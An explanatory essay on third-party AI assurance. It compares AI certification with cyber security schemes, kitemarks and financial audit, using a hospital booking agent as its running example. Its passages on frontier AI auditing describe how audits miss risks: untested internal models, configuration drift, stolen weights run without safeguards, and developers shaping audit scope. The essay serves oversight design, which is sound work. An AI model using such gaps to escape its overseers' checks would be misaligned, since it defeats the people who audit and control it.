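# Third-party AI assurance compared with cyber security auditing, kitemarks and financial audit

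## What assurance is, and how the older regimes work

Assurance means checking a claim against stated criteria and telling the people who rely on the claim what the check found. The term comes from accountancy and has spread to cyber security and quality management. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes AI assurance as measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the measurements against agreed benchmarks, and communicating the result. In third-party AI assurance, a body independent of both the maker and the buyer does this work. The practice is young, and governments and companies are modelling it on older regimes, chiefly financial audit, product marks such as the BSI Kitemark, and cyber security certification.

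Suppose a hospital manager is thinking of buying an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks as well as producing text. The agent answers patients' messages and books their appointments. It runs on a large language model that its supplier rents from one of the big AI companies. The manager wants to know that the agent won't tell a patient with chest pain to wait for a later appointment, show one patient's details to another, or book two patients into the same slot. The supplier promises all of this, and the manager has seen a successful demonstration, although demonstrations usually go well.

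### Who checks, and what the words mean

The usual vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from two international standards bodies. It classifies checks by who carries them out. If the supplier tests its own agent, that is a first-party check. If the hospital tries the agent on its own staff before signing a contract, that is a second-party check, because the hospital has a user's interest in the outcome. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no user interest. Even an outside consultant counts as first party if the supplier hires and controls them. Consumer groups, and regulators who enforce consumer protection law, count as second party because they represent users.

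"Independent" is also narrower than it sounds, because somebody still pays for the assessment. According to a training slide from NIST, the US standards agency, the third party has no interest in the sale but does have a financial interest in the assessment.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a UK government advisory body, gave the standard argument for going beyond a supplier's own tests in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). It argued that because of the company's business interests, outsiders can't trust its tests to reflect how the system really performs. Buyers could do the testing, but few have the skills, and forty hospitals running the same tests on the same agent would waste a good deal of money. However, Carnahan and Phelps write in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (2018), a NIST primer, that buyers and regulators generally accept the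 supplier's word where a failure would do little harm, where the law punishes false claims, or where someone can pull bad products off the market quickly. It might therefore be enough for an agent that books car washes, but probably not for one that answers patients.

An audit, in the ISO/IEC sense, is the process of gathering information about something and evaluating it objectively against requirements set in advance. Testing, which is narrower, follows a set procedure to determine particular characteristics, such as the share of sample messages that the agent answers correctly. Formally stating that the agent meets the requirements is a separate step, called attestation. An attestation is called a declaration when the supplier makes it and certification when a third party does. In accreditation, a recognised body attests that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent. A certification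 mark is a symbol that a maker may display once a certifier has approved the product.

ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity conveys assurance but does not, by itself, provide any contractual or other legal guarantee. A certificate therefore gives buyers less legal protection than many assume. If the certified agent fails, the hospital has a complaint against the supplier under its purchase contract, but it may not have one against the certifier.

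These roles link into a chain:

**standard → assessor → accreditor → the person who relies on the result**

A standards body writes the criteria. Without them, in the UK government's phrase, "we have advice, not assurance", because a reader has nothing to compare the assessor's opinion with. The standards body does not normally do the checking, and ISO issues no certificates. An assessor examines the agent against the standard, and an accreditor examines the assessor. Accreditation is often optional. ISO recommends that certifiers follow its rules for certification but lets each one decide whether to seek accreditation. The hospital manager at the end of this chain sees a certificate and has met none of the people behind it.

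Carnahan and Phelps explain that accreditors declare their own conformity to a further standard, and that peer assessment, in which similar bodies evaluate one another, can add confidence. There is therefore no final authority above the accreditors. That may be tolerable, but a fault at any link in the chain affects the manager. Even a scrupulous, accredited assessor will certify a dangerous agent if the standard covers booking but not medical replies.

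### Why anyone pays for a certificate

The economic case for all this machinery goes back to a paper about used cars. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not, bad goods can drive out good ones. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that hospitals value a sound agent at 100 and an unsound one at 40, but cannot tell them apart. If half the agents on sale are sound, an agent is worth 70 on average, so hospitals offer 70. A maker whose sound agent costs 80 to build and run loses 10 on every sale, so it leaves the market. The makers of unsound agents, whose costs are perhaps 30, stay. When hospitals realise that only unsound agents remain, they lower their offer to 40. A hospital and a maker would both have gained from the sale of a sound agent at 90, but that sale no longer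 happens.

If a share *s* of the agents is sound, the offer is 40 + 60*s*. The careful maker stays only if the offer is at least 80, which requires at least two thirds of the agents to be sound.

In Akerlof's own, harsher example, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell. The average car on offer then has quality *p*/2, which a buyer values at 3*p*/4. That is below *p* whatever *p* is, so no car sells.

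Now add a certifier. If it never errs and hospitals know this, they pay 100 for a certified agent, and the maker with costs of 80 comes back so long as the certificate costs less than 20 per agent. Real assessors do err. Suppose that equal numbers of sound and unsound makers apply, that every sound agent passes, and that a fraction *f* of the unsound ones slips through. A certified agent is then worth 40 + 60/(1 + *f*) on average, which gives:

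| Unsound agents that pass | Hospitals' offer for a certified agent | Highest fee the sound maker can bear |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 20 |
| one in five | 90 | 10 |
| half | 80 | 0 |
| all | 70 | none: the maker stays out |

A certifier that catches only half the unsound agents is worthless to the sound maker here, because any fee keeps that maker out. A strict test with a substantial fee can also deter unsound makers. An unsound maker who pays 10 for a one-in-ten chance of earning an extra 60 expects to lose money, and may not apply. A cheap, easy certificate attracts the makers with most to hide, which is an example of adverse selection. These effects also depend on hospitals knowing how good the certifier is. If they wrongly think it is lax, their offer stays low and the sound maker doesn't apply.

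Akerlof lists other market remedies for the lemons problem, including guarantees and brand names. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the economics literature, explain when these fall short. Buyers learn little from experience if they purchase rarely or cannot trace a failure to its cause. Warranties are uncommon for professional services because customers find the quality hard to judge even afterwards. These problems apply to the hospital agent, because a hospital buys such a system once in several years, and a patient who got poor advice and then recovered may never learn that the advice was poor.

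Some experimental evidence suggests that reputation alone is not enough. The economist John List compared how traders behaved in controlled experiments and in their ordinary marketplace. Sellers who expected to deal with a buyer again supplied better quality only when a third party could verify it. It is unclear how far this result from one marketplace applies to hospital software, though quality there is surely harder for buyers to judge.

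Certification can also inform buyers about products that do not have it. In *Certification and Market Transparency*, Stahl and Strausz (2017) note that sellers buy certification to signal quality, while buyers use it to inspect. They find that certification bought by sellers makes a market more transparent, because the lack of a certificate is also informative. In the hospital market, once everyone knows that a sound maker could get a certificate for 10, buyers have reason to doubt a supplier without one.

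### Cyber security

Cyber security has at least five kinds of check in common use, and they examine different things. The simplest is Cyber Essentials, a UK government-backed scheme that turned ten in October 2024. It covers five basic controls, which the security firm Cybertec Security, in *Cyber Essentials Plus for NHS Suppliers*, lists as firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and security updates. The applicant fills in a questionnaire about itself, and a qualified assessor reviews the answers. The certificate lasts twelve months, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Cyber Essentials vs. Cyber Essentials Plus*. The Plus version covers the same five controls but adds a hands-on audit of the applicant's systems, which an independent certifier must complete within three months of the basic certificate, according to ICAEW, the chartered accountants'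 institute. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page reports that more than 215,000 certificates have been issued and that a current one lets a firm bid for government contracts involving financial or personal data. NCSC, the UK's national cyber security agency, calls the basic level a mixture of self-assessment and independent audit, although the assessor is reviewing the applicant's own answers.

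ISO/IEC 27001 is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its security, not how any product performs. According to Carnahan and Phelps, a certifier for this type of standard compares the organisation's written policies and procedures with the standard, within a stated scope, and then keeps auditing whether people follow them. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same model to AI. A certificate of this type would show the hospital that the supplier has an orderly way of handling security risks, but not whether the agent leaks patient details.

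SOC 2 reports come from American accountancy. An accounting firm examines a service company's controls over security and, if the company wishes, over availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountants also test whether the controls worked over a period of months. The customer receives a long document, usually under a confidentiality agreement, with the accountants' opinion and a list of any tests that failed. Because there is no pass-or-fail badge, the customer has to read the report to judge the controls.

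The Common Criteria apply to products such as firewalls and smart cards. The maker sets out its security claims in a formal document, a licensed laboratory examines the product and its design against them, and a national scheme issues the certificate. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a 2021 survey in which certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. A supplier that changes its AI agent every few weeks could change it many times before certification finished.

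A penetration test is looser than any of these. Experts attack a system with its owner's permission and report the weaknesses they find. CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) distinguishes compliance assurance from risk assurance. Compliance assurance compares a system with a standard and needs independent third parties. Risk assurance starts from an open question, such as how a system works and what harm it might do, and depends on the judgement of whoever is asking. Outsiders can bring expertise to it, but their independence is not essential. Penetration testing is closer to risk assurance. A clean report means that these testers found no way in during the days they had, which is useful to know but is a weaker claim than certification makes.

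### Product marks

A mark gives shoppers the result of an assessment as a simple symbol. The Kitemark belongs to BSI, the British standards body, and dates from 1903. BSI tests samples of the product and audits the factory's quality controls before licensing the maker to display the mark, then makes repeat visits to check that standards hold. The UL mark originated in fire insurance. Dranove and Jin trace it to 1894, when the American fire underwriters' association set up a bureau that tested electrical fittings and devices for a fee and reported on their safety, so that makers of good equipment could distinguish themselves from inferior rivals. CE marking looks similar but often rests on much less assessment. It is the maker's claim that a product meets the European Union's legal requirements. For many ordinary goods, the maker may carry out the checks and sign the declaration alone, but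 riskier ones, including most medical devices above the lowest class, require the involvement of an outside body. In ISO/IEC's terms, the Kitemark signifies certification and CE marking often signifies a declaration, a difference few shoppers could explain.

### Financial audit

In a financial audit, a company's managers prepare the accounts, and an outside accounting firm examines a selection of transactions, the records behind them and the company's internal controls. The firm then gives an opinion on whether the accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud big enough to sway the decisions of people who use the accounts. It gives no opinion on whether the company is well run or its shares are a good buy. Large companies buy audits because the law requires them to. In the United States, Dranove and Jin note, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires public companies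 to file audited accounts every year and lets them file unaudited ones each quarter, a compromise between frequent reporting and careful checking.

Accountants have also worked out most explicitly what an assurance engagement has to contain. CDEI's roadmap takes five elements from them and proposes the same structure for AI. An engagement needs three parties (whoever is responsible for the thing under examination, the practitioner who examines it, and the user of the result), a subject that the practitioner can evaluate consistently, suitable criteria, enough evidence of good enough quality, and a conclusion. For the hospital agent, the parties are easy to name. The subject is awkward, because the agent consists of the supplier's software, a rented model and the hospital's own calendar. The criteria are a bigger problem, because there is no equivalent of the accounting rules on recording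 a lease for judging the right answer to an anxious message at two in the morning. The 2025 roadmap acknowledges that technical standards for AI systems, and for the people who assess them, are still developing.

### Two markets for AI assurance

"AI assurance" covers two trades that use many of the same terms but have little else in common. The larger one checks ordinary AI systems, such as recruitment software, credit scoring and the hospital agent, for the businesses and public bodies that buy or use them. Its sellers include professional services firms, specialised start-ups, vendors of testing software, and established certifiers such as BSI, which sells an algorithm auditing and dataset testing service alongside its Kitemark. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government counted more than 500 companies in the British market, though independent third-party firms make up a fairly small part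 of it. UKAS, the national accreditor, was still developing its accreditation of certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 after the roadmap came out.

That immaturity is not a sign of failure. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports interviews with experts from fields including aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. In every sector it looked at, certification was among the last parts of the regime to mature, after principles, standards and methods of assessment. A buyer who is shown an AI certificate that makes strong claims today should ask which of those earlier parts support it.

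The smaller trade audits frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines this work as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and how it guards them against theft. At present, it reports, most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When developers do give assessors deeper access, they use individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what gets published.

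Few organisations sell this kind of assurance, and Brundage and colleagues expect both for-profit and non-profit auditors among them. Their paper's author list gives an idea of the field. It includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate advanced models, and of the AI Underwriting Company, along with one author from UL Solutions, the corporate descendant of the fire underwriters' bureau of 1894. They signed as individuals, without implying their employers' endorsement. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), also test frontier models, but as a public function rather than a business.

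The people who rely on the results differ too. A hospital wants to know whether one product will do one job on its wards. Those who rely on a frontier audit include governments, investors, insurers and members of the public who may never buy anything from the developer. The hospital's agent falls under both trades because it runs on a rented model. An assessor hired by the supplier can send the agent thousands of test messages, inspect its bookings and read the supplier's procedures. The assessor can't find out how the developer trained the model or how well it protects the model from tampering, because the supplier doesn't know either. The hospital can make a report on the agent a condition of purchase, but it has no contract with the developer. For information about the model, it depends on whatever the developer and its auditor publish.

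## Deciding what is certified and against which criteria

The hospital manager asks the supplier for independent evidence about the agent, and the supplier sends a certificate. The manager needs to work out what it covers before asking who issued it. A certificate can cover how an organisation runs itself, one process, a product or a single claim. People easily confuse these because the certificates look alike.

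| What the certificate covers | Cyber security | Physical products | Finance | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An organisation's management | ISO/IEC 27001 | the factory quality checks behind a Kitemark | an auditor's opinion on a company's internal controls over its accounts | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| A process | a secure way of developing software | sterilising surgical instruments | a payroll bureau's handling of its clients' pay | a method of auditing for bias |
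| A product | a firewall certified under the Common Criteria | a smoke alarm with a Kitemark | a year's accounts | one version of the hospital agent |
| A claim | "this app encrypts stored messages" | "this watch is watertight at 50 metres" | "this charity spent the grant as agreed" | "this model finds 95% of the cases in this dataset" |

The comparison is inexact in places. A finished set of accounts is the closest thing finance has to a product, because managers prepare it and an outsider inspects it.

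A management certificate covers how the supplier works, so it would give the hospital no direct evidence of what the agent writes to a patient with chest pain. A process certificate is narrower, and the UK government considered it for the methods assessors use, such as a bias audit or a performance test. The hospital would learn that its assessor had used a recognised method to compare the agent's replies across patient groups, but it would still have to ask what the comparison found.

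A product certificate comes closest to answering the manager's question. It would apply to one version of the agent, running on one model and perhaps connected to a test calendar instead of the hospital's own. It may also be the hardest certificate to obtain, and the UK government left AI product certification out of its 2025 roadmap.

The hospital may learn little from a certified claim, even if the claim is true. Suppose part of the agent sorts messages into urgent and routine, and is tested on 10,000 messages, 100 of them urgent. It misses 20 of the urgent messages and wrongly marks 50 routine ones as urgent. Because it sorts 9,930 messages correctly, an assessor can truthfully confirm that it is 99.3% accurate, even though it misses one urgent message in five. A sorter that labelled every message routine would be 99% accurate. A more independent assessor would not help, because the problem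 is the choice of claim.

Financial auditors rarely have to decide what to assess, whereas two "AI audits" may have almost nothing in common. The AI audit firm BABL AI points out in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that a financial audit covers a company's financial position, while an AI engagement might cover a hiring algorithm's decisions, a risk model's behaviour across demographic groups, a chatbot's adherence to a content policy, or whether a company has carried out a risk assessment at all.

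### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The certificate in the supplier's email is quite likely to be for ISO/IEC 42001, which came out in December 2023. The think tank CEPA summarises its requirements briefly: companies must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. (A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that do the certifying.)

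*AI Governance and Assurance* (Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati, 2026), a set of slides for a BSI webinar, describes the standard's structure in more detail. The standard follows the plan-do-check-act cycle that ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001 also use. An organisation works out its circumstances, gives its leaders defined duties and plans how to handle risk. It then provides the staff and resources, runs its AI work according to the plan, measures the results, audits itself and corrects what went wrong. Two of the planning steps are specific to AI: a risk assessment and an impact assessment, which looks at the consequences for the people an AI system affects. An annex adds 38 controls on AI policies, data, the system's life cycle and dealings with third parties. The organisation decides which controls apply and has to justify the ones it leaves out.

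The annex includes a control on verifying and validating AI systems, but the supplier sets the pass mark, and the certifier checks that the supplier has a way of testing and follows it. One supplier might let its agent misjudge one urgent message in 200, write this limit down, test against it every quarter and investigate whenever the rate exceeds it. Another might do the same with a limit of one in 20, and both could hold the certificate.

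Some certificate holders read more into certification than it establishes. The BSI slides quote praise from certified clients, including a manager at Tonic Easy Medical who takes certification to mean that physicians can trust the company's system for guidance "that is reliable, accurate, and transparent". The guidance may well have those qualities, but showing that would require testing the guidance itself.

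A careful hospital manager can still get some use from the certificate. A certified supplier must have a risk assessment, an impact assessment and monitoring records, so the manager can ask to see them, along with the pass mark. The manager should also read the statement of scope, because the certificate might cover a different product line or only a single office.

### What BSI's testing service checks

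BSI's algorithm auditing and dataset testing service examines AI systems directly. The 2026 slides describe what appears to be the same work under the name AI Performance. The customer chooses the models and datasets, and BSI considers whether the data allow a check. The customer then uploads the model, the data and the scores it has already calculated. BSI runs its own tests, compares the results with the customer's scores, and issues a report and a confirmation letter. BSI tests for accuracy, bias and robustness (how well a system performs when its inputs vary), and takes several of its measures from ISO/IEC standards.

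So the service is somewhere between certifying a product and certifying a claim. BSI handles the product, but the letter confirms the customer's reported figures on data the customer supplied. The hospital would need to know whether those data represent its own patients. BSI also accepts a spreadsheet of predictions the model has already made instead of the model itself, which weakens the check further. BSI can then recalculate the scores, but it has to take the customer's word that the predictions came from the model on sale.

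The supported tasks are classification, finding and outlining objects in images, and biometric identification. BSI's first customer was DeepEyeVision, a Japanese company whose software looks for disease in images of the retina. This task suits the test because a specialist can label each image in advance and the software's answer is either right or wrong. The hospital agent writes free text and takes actions over several steps, which are not supported tasks. If it has a separate component that sorts urgent messages from routine ones, BSI could probably test that component, but the test would not cover what the agent then writes to the patient.

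### Why some auditors want to examine the whole company

Brundage and colleagues argue that, for frontier developers, even a thorough product test covers too little. They worry about what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor correctly assesses one part of a company and somebody then treats the finding as if it applied to the company's risks as a whole. The paper describes four ways this can happen.

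Portfolio blindness arises because a developer runs many models at once, including experimental versions, versions customised for particular clients, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor can find that the flagship model is well controlled and never see a riskier system run by the same developer. Configuration drift arises because a model's behaviour depends on the instructions, filters and tools around it, so an auditor who tested one set-up may know little about the one customers are using.

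The paper also warns that components that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still help to cause harm when other software links many of its small actions into a long task. Conversely, good controls can keep a worrying model fairly safe. Boundary mismatch, the last of the four, concerns security. A developer may guard its public service well but its internal storage badly, and a thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the public safeguards. According to the paper, at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen.

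Brundage and colleagues therefore want a lead auditor to combine evidence about a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware is included partly because a gap in the records of who used it may point to an undisclosed training run. Evidence about governance helps the auditor judge how far to trust the other evidence, for example by showing who wrote a safety document and under what pressure.

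They are surely right that the error is common, but that does not settle how much an auditor should examine. Whole-company audits are slow and expensive, and they concede that such audits are hard to achieve, which is one reason they grade audits by level of assurance. A broad audit isn't enough either. ISO/IEC 42001 already covers an organisation's management in general, and a buyer who assumes that a well-run company must have a safe agent is making much the same mistake in reverse. The hospital needs both an examination of the developer, covering things like theft and tampering, and a test of the agent as it will run on the hospital's own wards.

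### Two ways of writing criteria

Once the scope is settled, the assessor needs something to compare it with. Cyber security offers two very different models.

The designers of Cyber Essentials started from attacks that had already happened. Chris Ensor, a deputy director of the NCSC, recalls in its *Cyber Essentials* that industry had challenged GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, to name the controls that really mattered. Ensor and colleagues had been investigating attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable, but their techniques were "far from cutting edge", and the team concluded that one or more of five controls would have stopped them from getting further.

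The team then settled on a threat model, a statement of which attacker the scheme is supposed to stop. They chose someone attacking over the internet with publicly known tools, which excludes dishonest employees, burglars and foreign spy agencies with their own tools. Outside groups they consulted suggested many more controls. For each one, the team asked whether it would make a tangible difference against that attacker. They also considered that every addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive for applicants. They ended up with the original five controls.

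Without the threat model, the designers probably couldn't have kept the list so short. A committee with no particular attacker in mind would have struggled to leave out sensible measures such as staff training and off-site backups. The threat model has also helped with exceptions. Some large organisations have legitimate reasons for not implementing one of the five controls, and a newer route called Pathways lets them show that other measures make them equally resistant to a "commodity attack", the same threat the controls are meant to address.

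Cost also shaped the method of checking. Existing security assessments could be prohibitively expensive, so the designers chose a reviewed questionnaire, which they could offer at a fixed price, and reserved the hands-on audit in the Plus version for cases that needed more confidence. Ensor defends the resulting scheme on the grounds that organisations with the five controls in place are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than those without them. Firms that install the controls are probably more careful in other ways too, so the controls probably explain only part of the difference.

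The Common Criteria require much more documentation. The maker sets out its claims in a formal document called a security target, which describes the product, the threats it faces, the assumptions made about its surroundings and the security functions meant to counter the threats. The security target also sets how deeply the laboratory will examine the product. For some types of product, governments or groups of users publish a ready-made profile so that rival makers face the same requirements.

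The advantage of a security target is that buyers can read exactly what the laboratory checked. But if they don't read it, they may miss an assumption that makes the certificate useless to them. A similar document for the hospital agent might include the assumption that only trained staff type messages into it, when in fact patients will.

Precise certification takes time and money. In the survey that the UK government cites, the usual wait of six months to a year was a significant barrier to demand. That wait may be tolerable for the chip in a bank card, which changes rarely and is expensive to replace once millions of people carry it. But if a supplier updates an AI agent every three weeks, the agent would have gone through about nine to seventeen updates by the time the certificate arrived.

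A group of hospitals could follow the Cyber Essentials method fairly closely. They would start from records of what had gone wrong with similar agents, if such records exist, and choose a threat model of ordinary patients writing in their usual way and the occasional prankster using tricks from the internet. They might then keep three controls. The agent can't open a medical record until separate software has confirmed the patient's identity, the calendar rejects double bookings, and a nurse sees every message that mentions chest pain or breathlessness.

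An assessor could check all of these quickly and without a theory of how language models behave, because ordinary software around the model enforces them. They cover the supplier's promises about privacy and double bookings fairly well. They do less for the third promise, about chest pain, because a patient may describe it only as "a weight on me since breakfast".

### Which AI standards exist in late 2026

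Many AI standards have been published, but they deal mainly with management and measurement. Besides ISO/IEC 42001, there are ISO/IEC documents on measuring classification performance, bias and the robustness of neural networks, all of which BSI's testing draws on. The UK government noted in 2025 that many measurement and assessment standards were new and not yet widely used. A measurement standard can specify how to calculate the difference in error rates between two groups of patients, but it generally doesn't set a limit on how large that difference may be.

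The most ambitious attempt to fill the gap began in May 2023, when the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards to support the EU AI Act. Standards written at the Commission's request to support a particular law are called harmonised standards. If a company follows one that the EU has published in its Official Journal, regulators presume that the company meets the matching legal requirements. The European Files lists the ten areas the request covers: risk management, data governance and quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cyber security, quality management and conformity assessment.

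Work on the standards has been slow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Union cited the delay when it amended the AI Act in 2026. By October 2026 there was one harmonised standard, and the rest were still in development.

| Subject | Document | Position in autumn 2026 |
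|---|---|---|
| Management of AI in an organisation | ISO/IEC 42001 | published in 2023, not written for the AI Act |
| Quality management for the AI Act | EN 18286 | published in 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | draft |
| Cyber security of high-risk systems | prEN 18282 | draft |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | draft |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | draft |
| General-purpose models | none | the Commission has not asked for one |

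The finished standard is again about management. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a quality management system covering governance, documentation and control over the life cycle of an AI system. BSI's slides call the standard product-focused, in contrast to the organisation-wide ISO/IEC 42001, so it should bring an assessor closer to the agent, but it still concerns how the supplier works. The drafts that would apply more directly to the system itself are late. The cyber security draft, as summarised in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, covers attackers who corrupt training data, tamper with ready-made components, craft inputs that cause a model to make errors, or extract confidential information. The hospital would like an assessor to check for most of these attacks. The risk management draft was open for public comment in Germany until 11 November 2026,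 according to the German standards body DIN (2026).

For general-purpose models, such as the one behind the hospital agent, the Commission points developers to a Code of Practice instead. It presents the code as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard, but following the code does not bring the same legal presumption.

### When a developer writes its own criteria

Without common standards, an auditor can assess a frontier developer against the developer's own safety framework, which sets out the dangers the company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use these frameworks together with the law and industry best practice.

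European rules also leave some of the criteria to developers. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must allocate four kinds of responsibility for risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe the allocation in its own framework. The code names the categories, but the developer decides much of what goes in them. Similarly, the draft standard on risk management for AI systems requires providers to set their own objective criteria for how much risk is acceptable, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*.

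When an auditor holds each developer to its own commitments, vague commitments are harder to fail than specific ones. Suppose one developer promises that two separate teams will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and that it will release nothing until both have finished. A second developer promises to take appropriate measures. During the year, the first releases a model when only one team has finished, and the second does hardly any testing. The auditor must report a failure at the first developer but will have trouble finding one at the second.

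Auditing a company against its own framework can push it towards vaguer promises, because the people who draft next year's framework will notice that vague promises are easier to meet. The company can also rewrite an awkward promise before the audit. Readers can't compare two clean reports, since the companies may have promised quite different things.

Such audits still have some use. Without one, outsiders might never learn that the second team hadn't finished. Developers also know their own systems better than anyone else, so if outsiders drew up the whole list of tests, they would probably miss a good deal.

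Older regimes also let the company set some of the criteria. Under the Common Criteria, a maker writes its own security target, but it draws on a shared catalogue of requirements, and a buyer can insist on a published profile. A company's managers choose some of their accounting methods, but only from those the accounting rules allow. In both cases the company works within rules it did not write, whereas frontier AI so far has few such rules.

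Auditors can make up for some of this. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should be free to define their own measures and criteria, rather than merely validate the approach the company selected. An auditor could give one opinion on whether the company kept its promises and another on whether the promises were good enough. The auditor could also name the version of the framework and list both what has changed since the last audit and any promises that are too vague to check. The second developer's report would then be much less favourable.

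### Whether it is too early to certify

Judging whether promises are good enough requires a standard, and experts may not agree on one. The UK government raised this problem in 2025 when it considered certifying the methods of AI assessors. It wrote that best practice was still emerging and that certification "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist". It added that a certificate is static, which would make it harder for firms to adopt better methods as they learned them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* finds "no settled science of frontier assessment" for the most advanced models. Benchmarks saturate, meaning that the leading models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them, and assessors often fail to report how uncertain their results are.

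Suppose two competent assessors give the hospital agent the same 1,000 messages. One accepts "ring the surgery when it opens" as a reply to a vague chest complaint, and passes 97% of the agent's answers. The other insists on directions to emergency care, and passes 88%. Doctors might well disagree in the same way. If a certifier adopts either rule and issues a certificate, the question will look settled to the manager even though the profession has not settled it.

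This is a good argument against certifying that an AI system is safe in general, but it is much weaker against narrow baselines. Cyber Essentials required only reasonable agreement that five controls would stop a common sort of attack, not agreement across the security profession on what good security is. Similarly, doctors who disagree about the vague chest complaint will agree at once that the agent must not show one patient's results to another. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), an American digital rights group, says that AI frameworks set in advance can establish baselines so that assessors don't skip the fundamental issues, and that comparison with a defined standard can be highly compelling in getting people to act.

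A requirement seems ready for early certification if people who disagree about most other things accept it, if two assessors would nearly always reach the same answer, and if failing it would be bad however good the rest of the system is. The identity check and the booking lock meet all three conditions, and some ordinary security measures for storing a frontier model's weights may too. A judgement that a model can't help anyone build a weapon doesn't meet them, and an assessor would do better to report the tests and their uncertainty than to certify the conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, favours letting evaluation science, best practice and tools advance alongside longer-term standards. Its members have an obvious interest in avoiding binding requirements too soon, but baselines of this kind are compatible with the approach it favours.

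The European experience suggests that both waiting and hurrying cause problems. While the standards bodies sought agreement across ten areas, companies went without nearly all of the criteria they had expected. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, which let them skip the usual formal vote on a standard if the public enquiry went well. A vote is one way a standards body finds out whether there is a consensus, so skipping it raises the British worry again, in a new form. The European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the drafting process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

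A baseline can also be too narrow to matter. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of New York City's law on auditing hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too small to change employers' behaviour much. Buyers may also think a baseline certificate covers more than it does, and certifiers have commercial reasons to let them. In its slides, BSI promises customers of its testing service an "AI Mark of Trust" for what is essentially a check on classification performance, bias and robustness. A certificate headed "identity and booking controls, agent version 4.2" would be harder to sell, but the hospital manager would be very unlikely to misunderstand what it covers.

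## Giving the assessor access and stating the level of confidence

Suppose the hospital and the supplier agree on three narrow criteria: the identity check, the booking lock and the rule that a nurse sees every message mentioning chest pain. The assessor then needs enough access to the agent to judge whether it meets them. The supplier offers a test login and a folder of policies. The assessor could write a report from these, but it probably wouldn't be very useful.

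Firms are often reluctant to give assessors information, and the UK government found that assessors regard this lack of access as a barrier to their work. Some firms worry about commercial secrets or put product deadlines first, and others don't realise that their systems carry risks. Firms may also fear sharing too much when nobody has told them what an assessor needs. The government therefore plans to have a group of industry and professional bodies map the information that each type of AI assurance requires.

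### What each kind of access lets an assessor conclude

Brundage and colleagues list the material that an auditor of a frontier developer might need. Much of it has a counterpart for the hospital agent.

| Access | What the assessor can learn | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and written statements | what the company intends, and what it says it does | whether anyone follows the policy |
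| Ordinary queries | how the system answers the assessor's own tests | failures the tests did not provoke, other versions of the system |
| Queries with safeguards switched off | what the model could do if the safeguards failed | how often they fail in use |
| Model internals | signs of abilities or behaviour that the answers don't reveal | whatever current methods can't interpret |
| Logs and computing records | what the system did, and which models the company trained | activity that the company kept out of the records |
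| Board minutes and release decisions | who knew about a problem and what they decided | conversations that nobody wrote down |
| Staff interviews | how people do the work in practice | what staff don't know or won't say |

With black-box access, the assessor can only send messages and see the replies. White-box access shows the assessor everything inside the model, and grey-box access is somewhere in between. Suppose an assessor with black-box access asks the hospital agent 2,000 times for another patient's records, and the agent refuses every time. The assessor knows only that those 2,000 requests failed. If the supplier also shows the assessor the code that controls access to the records, and that code releases nothing until the patient has logged in, the assessor can conclude that no wording will get round it, unless there is a bug elsewhere. The assessor might learn more from an hour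 of reading code than from a month of queries. Nobody can check the agent's medical advice this way, because the advice comes from the model's weights and not from rules that a person can read.

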